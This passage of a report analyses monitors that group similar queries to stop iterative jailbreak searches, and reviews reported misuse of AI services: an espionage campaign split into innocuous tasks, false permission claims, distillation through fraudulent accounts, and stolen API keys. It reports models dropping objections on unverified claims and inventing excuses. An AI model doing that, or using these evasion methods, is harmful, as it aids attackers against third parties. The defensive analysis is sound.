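| Rebuild all the clusters | about d × N² | 1,000 trillion |
| Compare with every earlier conversation | d × N | 1 billion |
| Compare with every cluster centre | d × M | 5 million |

Five million multiplications and as many additions come to about 10 million FLOPs. A safety classifier with 4 billion parameters uses about 800 times as many on a single token, so the comparison adds almost nothing to the cost of scoring the request. The whole cost per request is

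cost = standard monitor + d × M + M × log M + q × second model

where the term M × log M covers sorting the clusters by similarity, and q is 1 if the request goes to the second model and 0 if it doesn't. The second model is the expensive part because it has to read several conversations, but the monitor rarely calls it.

Brown and colleagues measured a delay close to that of the standard monitor alone for about 99% of requests. The rest take noticeably longer. On a service with a million requests a day, that is about 10,000 slower requests, many of them probably from people whose legitimate work resembles an attack, such as security engineers. The monitor's memory use grows in proportion to the number of clusters.

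### Tests on simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues hid attacks in a stream of harmless conversations taken from records of coding agents and web chats. The harmful conversations came from an automated attack that solved cybersecurity contest tasks through many separate accounts. A standard monitor caught this attack only about a fifth as often as earlier agent attacks. The researchers called all the conversations in one attack a campaign, and counted it as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. They used 50 attack tasks and repeated the test five times with new harmless conversations.

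Both monitors used the same small model, GPT-4.1-mini, as their judge, so the clustering monitor did not benefit from a better one. A harmless conversation counts as blocked in the false positive rate (FPR) if the monitor refused anything in it.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
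| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard, lower threshold | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Clustering, lower threshold | 85.0% | 4.30% |

At similar false positive rates, grouping raised the share of campaigns caught by roughly 6 to 12 percentage points in the smaller stream and 11 points in the larger one. Brown and colleagues say that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, although the gap here is about as wide at 100 as at 10. In the last two rows, the standard monitor had to interrupt more than twice as many harmless conversations as the grouping monitor to catch 85% of campaigns.

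Even the better monitor interrupts many people. One of the streams contained 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. A false-positive rate of 1.47% would interrupt about 400 harmless conversations, more than the total number of harmful ones. A real service would probably have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

A campaign may also achieve much of its aim before the first refusal, so the researchers counted how many harmful steps the attacker took before detection. At the 99th percentile, among the campaigns slowest to be detected, the clustering monitor cut this count by about 30%, from 37.2 steps with the standard monitor to 25.4. That difference could decide whether an attack that needs 30 steps succeeds, but an attack that needs ten could still finish undetected.

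The test policy prohibited tasks from hacking contests and allowed ordinary security work. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that such a policy can block legitimate defensive work, so the false positive rate could be higher on a service with many security customers than in their stream.

### Jailbreaks that attackers reuse

Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its internal scores. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions, under 1,159 user IDs. Brown and colleagues had designed the monitor for attacks spread over many accounts, but it also caught ordinary jailbreaks. Attackers who found a promising approach tried variants of it in later sessions, even after changing user ID, and the monitor grouped the variants in the same clusters.

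The more related text the monitor had collected from other sessions, the more often it flagged harmful requests. The share of flagged requests also rose when a conversation grew beyond about 2,000 tokens, but it stopped rising after about 8,000.

Grouping similar queries across accounts reduces the value of a universal jailbreak, which is worth the effort of preparing only if it is reused. If every use adds an example to the same cluster, the jailbreak becomes easier to detect the more it is used. The effect is strongest for jailbreaks that people share or sell, because the monitor collects evidence from all their users at once.

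### Iterative attacks against a clustering monitor

Sabolić and colleagues tested a version of the monitor on attacks that try to get a harmful request past a safety classifier. The attacker learned only whether the defence allowed or blocked each query. The defender saw only the text of the queries, not which account had sent them.

Their version is simpler than the original. A language model first judges each query on its own, and the monitor adds the query to a cluster whatever the verdict. When a cluster reaches five distinct queries, a second model reads them and decides whether they form an attack. If it decides they do, the monitor blocks every later query that falls into that cluster. In Brown and colleagues' version, the second model instead judges each request it sees separately.

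If the second model classifies the cluster as harmless, it reviews the cluster again each time the number of queries slightly more than doubles, at 11, 23, 47, 95 and so on. Each review covers at most eight queries, starting with any the first model blocked. A cluster with 1,000 distinct queries therefore gets only eight reviews.

The researchers chose 35 HarmBench requests, most of which were hard to get past a classifier. A search succeeded if the defence allowed a query that contained the complete harmful request. In their variant of Best-of-N, a language model wrote many introductions to the request without using the results of earlier tries, whereas the usual version shuffles letters.

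| Attack | Query budget per request | ASR, each query judged alone | ASR with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's automated search | 250,000 | 77% | 0% |
| PAIR | 9,600 | 80% | 9% |
| Best-of-N variant | 4,800 | 60% | 11% |

With 35 requests, 9% is three successes and 11% is four, so the monitor did about equally well against both attacks. Zero successes in 35 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. But the drop from 27 or 28 successes to three or none is far too large to be chance.

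As a rough estimate, if every failed PAIR search used its full budget, PAIR needed at most 12,000 queries per success without clustering and at least 100,000 with it. The monitor therefore increased the number of queries per success more than eightfold. The increase can't be calculated for AISI's search, which never succeeded against the monitor.

Hard requests may have helped the defender, because they take longer searches, which produce more queries to group. So Sabolić and colleagues also tried AISI's search on ten easier requests. The search got all ten past the classifier within about 12,000 queries without clustering, but none in 30,000 with it. The monitor blocked each attack's cluster within its first five queries.

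The choice of the first model made little difference. With three other models in that role, PAIR succeeded on one or two of 15 requests. The attack's settings had a larger effect, and after some tuning PAIR succeeded on about 26% of requests within the original query budget and 49% with ten times as many queries. The researchers then improved the first model's instructions, and the tuned attack succeeded on none of 15 requests, with no increase in blocked harmless queries. An attack's success rate against a defence therefore depends on how much work has gone into each.

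They also built a second monitor, modelled on Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use its models. It groups queries by their text, by a short summary, and by a classifier's internal representation of them. The model that judges each group reads only summaries, which exposes less of what customers wrote. This monitor also stopped every run of AISI's search.

Attackers who adapted to the monitors regained success rates of up to 100%, so the low rates apply only to existing attacks in their unmodified form.

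The runs that produced these success rates contained no harmless traffic, which could have made the attack clusters easier to recognise. In a separate test, the researchers mixed in 5 to 50 harmless queries for every attack query, and the attack still formed about the same number of clusters, which gives some reassurance. They also did not judge the protected model's replies, so a success means only that a query got past the defence. The reply might still have been a refusal or a poor answer.

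### How a blocked cluster ends the search

An iterative attack depends on some queries passing and others failing. Even if only one in a hundred passes, a verdict can provide up to 0.08 bits of information on average. Once the monitor has blocked the cluster, every query is refused, whether or not the latest change improved the prompt. The verdicts then provide no information, and the attacker can no longer tell which changes to keep.

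By the earlier estimate, the number of queries a guided search needs grows without limit as the information per query approaches zero. AISI's search took 660,000 queries when Davies and colleagues ran it against Anthropic's classifiers. Here it never succeeded because it lost its feedback within a few queries.

Best-of-N doesn't use feedback, so losing it has no effect. The monitor instead stops the attack directly by refusing every later query in the cluster, including variations that would have passed the first model. This sets p to zero for those queries in the formula for repeated tries, so (1 − p)^N stays at 1 however large N becomes.

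As with Blacklight, opening new accounts doesn't help the attacker, even where fake accounts cost only a few cents, because the monitor blocks a cluster of similar queries regardless of which account sends them.

Clustering offers less protection against ReNeLLM, which made about four calls per request to older target models. So few calls would give the monitor little to group unless other people had sent similar queries.

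### The burden on ordinary users

Grouping also made the defence block more harmless queries. Sabolić and colleagues first sent 20,000 harmless queries from public collections of chats, so that the monitor had clusters to work with, and then mixed attacks into more harmless traffic. The complete defence blocked 3.5% of the harmless queries, compared with 0.35% for the first model alone.

| | Without grouping | With grouping |
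|---|---|---|
| FPR | 0.35% | 3.5% |
| Harmless queries blocked per million | 3,500 | 35,000 |
| Average time between blocks for a customer who sends 20 queries a day | 14 days | 1.4 days |

Grouping therefore caused nine out of ten blocked queries in the last column. The total block rate is 70 times the refusal rate that Anthropic measured for its latest classifiers on real traffic, and few companies would accept a rate that high.

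The average also doesn't show how unevenly the blocks would affect customers. When the monitor wrongly blocks a cluster, it refuses everyone who asks about that subject from then on. Most customers might never notice, but someone who works on the subject every day would find the service nearly useless. Rewording the question often wouldn't help, because the monitor groups queries by meaning.

Harmless clusters on popular subjects are more likely to be blocked by mistake because the second model reviews them more often. Suppose each review of a harmless cluster has an independent 1% chance of wrongly blocking it. A cluster with five distinct queries gets one review, while a cluster with 1,000 gets eight, which raises the chance to 7.7%. Errors on the largest clusters also affect the most people, because those clusters attract the most new queries.

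Sabolić and colleagues call their false positive rate a lower bound. They started with about 803,000 prompts and kept only the 560,000 or so that language models classified as clearly harmless. The removed prompts included some with mild profanity and some role-play requests. Real customers send such prompts too, and a monitor is more likely to block them.

Changing the settings did not solve the problem. Lowering the similarity a query needs to join a cluster puts more harmless queries in large mixed clusters, some of which the second model then blocks. Raising it reduces the FPR but splits an attack into more clusters, making the attack harder to recognise. Waiting for up to 20 queries before the first review saved many calls to the second model but left the FPR about the same. Changing the amount of harmless traffic per attack query also made little difference to the FPR, which stayed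 at about 4%.

### Why rare attacks make the problem harder

A monitor that blocks 3.5% of harmless queries would be more acceptable if most of its blocks stopped attacks. Whether they do depends on the base rate, the share of all queries that are harmful. Let h be this share, r the share of harmful queries that the monitor blocks, and f its FPR. The share of blocked queries that are really harmful is

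h × r / [h × r + (1 − h) × f]

Axelsson (1999) applied this formula in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* to systems that search computer logs for signs of a break-in. His example was a small office network that produces a million log entries a day, of which 20 come from intruders. A detector that catches all 20 and wrongly flags one harmless entry in 100,000 produces about ten false alarms, so two thirds of its alarms are correct. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, it produces about 1,000 false alarms, and only 2% of its alarms are correct. Axelsson expected the person in charge to start ignoring the alarms well before that point.

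The next table applies the formula to a monitor that blocks 90% of harmful queries. The 90% and the base rates are assumptions.

| Share of queries that are harmful | Correct blocks at FPR 3.5% | Correct blocks at FPR 0.35% | Correct blocks at FPR 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 21% | 72% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.26% | 2.5% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.003% | 0.03% | 8% |

If one query in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of harmful queries with an FPR of 3.5% blocks almost 400 harmless queries for every harmful one it blocks. Catching every harmful query would only raise the share of correct blocks from 0.26% to 0.28%. With a 90% catch rate, half the blocks would be correct if the FPR were about 0.009%, nearly 400 times lower than the one Sabolić and colleagues measured. Axelsson concluded from the same arithmetic that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit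 what a detector can do. He doubted that any detector could reach a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 and still catch most intrusions.

Tests with many attacks can hide this problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined a related task, detecting AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector scored a random attack higher than a random harmless case about 88% of the time. But with a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, and with attacks making up 2% of cases, only 7.6% of its alerts were correct. If attacks made up 0.1% of cases, the calculated share of correct alerts fell to 0.4%, or about one in 250. The choice of harmless cases mattered as much as the rarity of attacks, because several detectors flagged attack-like harmless cases more often than ordinary ones. A test on clearly harmless chats, like the one by Sabolić and colleagues,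 leaves out many of the difficult cases.

A company can make false positives less harmful even if it can't make them rare. It could check a suspicious cluster more closely instead of refusing everything in it, as Jain and colleagues suggested for perplexity filters. Sabolić and colleagues point out that the second model runs much less often than the first, so a company could use a stronger one. If a further check correctly released nine out of ten harmless clusters, and these were of typical size, the FPR would fall from 3.5% to about 0.67%. That is still almost twice the rate without grouping, and any attack released by mistake would again give the attacker feedback.

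### Trained models and account information

The 3.5% comes from general-purpose models that followed written instructions but weren't trained for the task. A specially trained monitor might do much better. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an embedding model on 3.6 million requests to place the parts of a divided harmful task close together. Their monitor also groups queries from all users without account information. It caught more than 76% of new harmful tasks with a false positive rate below 0.2%.

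That low false positive rate may not carry over to other traffic. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a team with the same lead author, tested TwinGate on a different collection of requests without retraining it. They allowed each monitor to block at most 1% of harmless requests that resembled parts of an attack, and at most 0.5% of unrelated requests. At a setting that met the first limit, TwinGate blocked 43% to 63% of the unrelated requests. A clustering monitor like that of Brown and colleagues met both limits, but only at a setting where it blocked virtually nothing.

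The test concerned attacks in which each request is harmless and the harm comes only from combining the answers. Ordinary users make the same requests, so two services could have identical records even though one person collects all the answers in the first and unrelated people receive them in the second. A monitor with access only to the requests cannot distinguish these cases, however good its language model is. The researchers conclude that a defence also needs something such as a reliable way to link accounts, a real cost for each new identity, or control over how people use the answers.

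Iterative jailbreaking is a more favourable case for the defender, because each attempt carries some version of the harmful request. Account information could still help reduce false positives. If 1,000 customers each ask a similar question once, they have probably run into the same problem, whereas 1,000 versions from a handful of accounts look much more like a search for a wording that works. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) groups activity by user ID, but its method assumes that an attacker keeps to one account. Sabolić and colleagues' monitor had no account data, so its false positive rate is a poor guide to what a company could achieve by combining query content with its own account records.

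## Enforcement and attacks on deployed services

Besides the text of a query, a company that runs an AI service can see which account sent it, how the customer pays, where the traffic comes from and what else the account has been doing. Companies use this information to decide whom to investigate, ask for proof of identity or ban. Their reports on misuse are a rare public record of attacks outside the laboratory, although each company chooses which cases to publish.

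### Stated policies and their effects

Google says it limits misuse of its Gemini models by using classifiers, building protections into the model and closing malicious accounts. OpenAI's stated policy is to ban accounts that break its rules and, where appropriate, share its findings with partners (*Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, 2025).

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company can require users to verify their identity if they seem to be reselling access or working from a country where it doesn't offer its models, and it bans accounts that fail the check. It also tries to trace suspicious accounts to a single organisation and act against all of them together, which sets an attacker back far more than losing one account at a time.

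OpenAI began investigating a scam group in Cambodia after a lead from WhatsApp, according to its report *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. Outside leads matter because each developer then sees only part of what the attackers do.

The effect of enforcement is hard to measure. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. That count shows that the company enforces its rules, but it doesn't measure how many attackers escape notice or return under another name, or how many innocent customers lose their accounts.

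Only one of the misuse cases that Anthropic reported for December 2025 to August 2026 involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and that case was an attempt to copy a model. This fits the company's statement that those models have stronger safeguards against cyber misuse. But it is weak evidence, because Anthropic can only report misuse it has noticed, and it chose these cases for being notable or new.

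### An espionage campaign that looked harmless in pieces

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a program the group built to divide each attack into small technical tasks and give them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Anthropic doesn't mention a long search for a working prompt.

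The campaign was detected because of its sustained activity. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, which no person could do by hand. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The program kept records between sessions so that an attack could continue over several days, so no single session contained the whole attack. Brown and colleagues designed their clustering monitor to catch this kind of campaign.

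Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful. The company did not publish the date of the first attack, so outsiders can't tell how long the campaign ran before anyone noticed.

Anthropic's examples show how little time a defender has. In one, Claude took one to four hours to get from a first scan of the target to a foothold inside its network, with two to ten minutes of human review. In another, it took two to six hours to copy a database and sort the contents. A monitor that needs a full day of activity to recognise such an attack could be too late for the first victim, even if it protects later ones.

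Claude's errors also slowed the attackers. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. In response to the campaign, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and started work on a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

### Attackers who claimed to have permission

The false story about defensive testing was typical of real attackers. Cisco's security research group, Talos, studied logs of what attackers had typed into AI coding tools, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The attackers had accidentally exposed these logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

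Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, reports that most of the time the attacker simply claimed to have permission, and the model complied. It reports no sophisticated encoding or elaborate trick prompts. Attackers commonly claimed to own the system or to be taking part in a hacking contest or a bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting security flaws. Some also spread risky work over several sessions or stored a general claim of permission in the tool's saved instructions.

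In one case, a man used an AI tool over five sessions to build a bulk email system. The model first objected that the recipients had never signed up and called the plan close to phishing. He then claimed they were former users of his website. The model accepted this without proof, dropped its objection and invented an explanation for file names that contradicted him.

Refusals sometimes came too late. Another user, who appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, said he was testing his home network's defences against floods of traffic. The model began to object when it became clear that the traffic would come from other people's devices, but it had already written the basic tool. In a separate set of 64 sessions, the model refused to run an exploit on a live website without written authorisation, but in other conversations it accepted a short claim that the site belonged to the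 user.

These logs are good evidence that simple claims can work, but they can't show how often. Cisco Talos did not publish the total number of logs or a success rate. Careful attackers are less likely to leave their files exposed, so the sample may miss those who use more advanced methods. The researchers acknowledge that some of the people in it may have been honest security testers. Most of the cases concern hacking and spam, where the same request can be legitimate or criminal, so they reveal little about the stricter classifiers that guard against biological weapons.

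In the May edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group described similar behaviour by hackers who told Gemini to act as a security expert and gave it a false account of their research. Such stories do not always work. The February edition described a China-based group that used Gemini several days a week, but its activity triggered safety systems, and Gemini did not help it create the prohibited tools it wanted.

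A false claim of permission takes less effort than either brute force or a precision attack, because it requires only a few messages and almost no skill. It also gives a detector of repeated attempts very little to find. The image detector from 2019 needed 50 earlier queries before it could react, and Sabolić and colleagues' monitor needed five distinct queries in a cluster, so neither would catch an attacker who succeeds with the second message.

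Most of the activity comes after the model starts complying, when it carries out the work. In one operation that Cisco Talos studied, an AI assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions in two sessions as its user tried to get into paid AI services and live camera feeds. A monitor that follows what an account does after the model starts complying would have much more to examine than one that looks only for repeated jailbreak attempts. But an honest security tester can produce just as many actions of the same kind. To tell a tester from an attacker, the company has to check whether the user's claim to have permission is true, which it cannot establish by analyzing the prompt.

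### Checking who the user is

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about biology. It described two accounts whose users worked on toxins, mostly for medical purposes but within state-supported research programmes that raised concerns about weapons. Its biological safety classifier let most of this work through, as intended, because the classifier is meant to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, and these users were experts working on new molecules that could become medicines or poisons.

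Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude. Information about the accounts gave the company grounds to act where the classifier had not. Anthropic now argues that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users. It also wants to keep enough data to recognise misuse later. These measures require honest researchers to prove who they are and give up some privacy.

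The same company found a network of more than 20 dating apps whose owner used Claude to play over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks of April 2026, these characters sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 users, who believed they were talking to humans. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and the model stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. The fraud lay in what the apps told their customers, so even a perfect reading of a single conversation could have missed it.

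### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

The largest documented campaigns aimed to copy models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Distillation is a normal technique, but Anthropic and Google prohibit using it to copy their models without permission. Copying a model is not jailbreaking, because most of the requests are ones that the model is supposed to answer. However, these campaigns show how many queries an organisation can send through false accounts and how well bans stop it.

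Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Anthropic competes with them, and outsiders can't check its evidence in full.

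Anthropic noticed the campaigns by comparing accounts. A single request for expert data analysis looks harmless, but it looks suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations aimed at the same narrow skill. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests. Anthropic identified the companies responsible using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from industry partners.

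By September, Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, the developer of the Qwen models. The next table shows the traffic of four companies over periods for which Anthropic also counted the accounts. The last column assumes that each company's accounts shared its traffic equally.

| Company | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
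|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Peak day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

Many ordinary customers send more than six requests a day. A daily limit per account would have slowed Alibaba but not affected Moonshot, so the company has to compare accounts to find a campaign like Moonshot's.

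Bans alone did not stop the campaigns. When Anthropic closed a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. Many of the accounts came from commercial services that resell access to AI models. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers.

At Alibaba's peak rate, AISI's brute-force search of 660,000 queries would have taken a little over five hours. If the classifier flagged 1% of those queries and the company banned each account after seven flags, the search would lose about 940 accounts, less than a fifth of the group that Anthropic closed. An organisation with such resources could therefore complete the search despite the bans. A monitor that blocks similar queries from every account would be a bigger obstacle.

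One part of the copying did resemble a jailbreak search. Claude and Gemini normally show users only a summary of their reasoning, and the copiers wanted the full text. One company sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to find ones that revealed Claude's reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the company used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. If that campaign had a million exchanges, the search would have added only about 1% more queries. As with a universal jailbreak, the search was worthwhile despite its many failures because the successful techniques could be reused.

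Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to extract Gemini's reasoning. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. That is a better result than banning accounts after millions of exchanges, but Google did not report how many accounts took part or how many prompts the attackers sent before the systems reacted.

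Stronger safeguards may also lead attackers to switch models. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up when the safeguards spoiled its results. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. One of the hackers in the Cisco Talos logs spent a lot of time trying to persuade a model that kept refusing, then moved to one without restrictions, which did the work. An attacker has little reason to jailbreak a model if a less protected one is good enough and takes less time and money to use. Making a model harder to jailbreak therefore protects the public most when no such alternative exists.

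### When someone else pays for the ban

Attackers can avoid much of the effect of a ban by opening accounts in bulk or stealing them. Google Threat Intelligence Group found hackers using automated tools to register accounts, share them and exploit free trials. The provider then pays for the computation, and the attacker loses almost nothing when an account is banned. Providers can sometimes link such accounts. OpenAI (2025) connected several ChatGPT accounts to one Russian-speaking operator who was developing malware, and banned them.

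Attackers can shift the cost of using an AI service to another customer by stealing that customer's API key, a secret code that programs use to access the service and that determines who is charged for each request. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist used Claude to help attack European political parties, news organisations and think tanks. The attacks ran for a month entirely on stolen keys, according to Anthropic. In one of them, the activist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns.

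The keys came from Anthropic's customers rather than from its own systems. Anthropic charged those customers for the activist's requests and attributed the requests to them in its records. Such misuse is harder to detect with a monitor that relies on account history, because most of the account's past traffic is legitimate and the owner may still be using the key. Blocking the key stops the attacker but may also shut down the owner's product.

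Hackers whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack more organisations, including a French retail chain. A Russian-speaking group stole keys from a company that sells AI services, then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. The group wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it.

Stolen keys lower two terms in the earlier formula for the cost of bans, the price of a query and the price of a replacement account. If AISI's search had run on a stolen key, the key's owner would have been billed the $330. Stealing a key still takes work, and buying one costs money, but Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a thriving black market for stolen keys. A customer can limit the damage by capping the spending on each key. At AISI's price of $0.0005 per query, a $50 cap would end the search after 100,000 queries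 unless the attacker had other keys.
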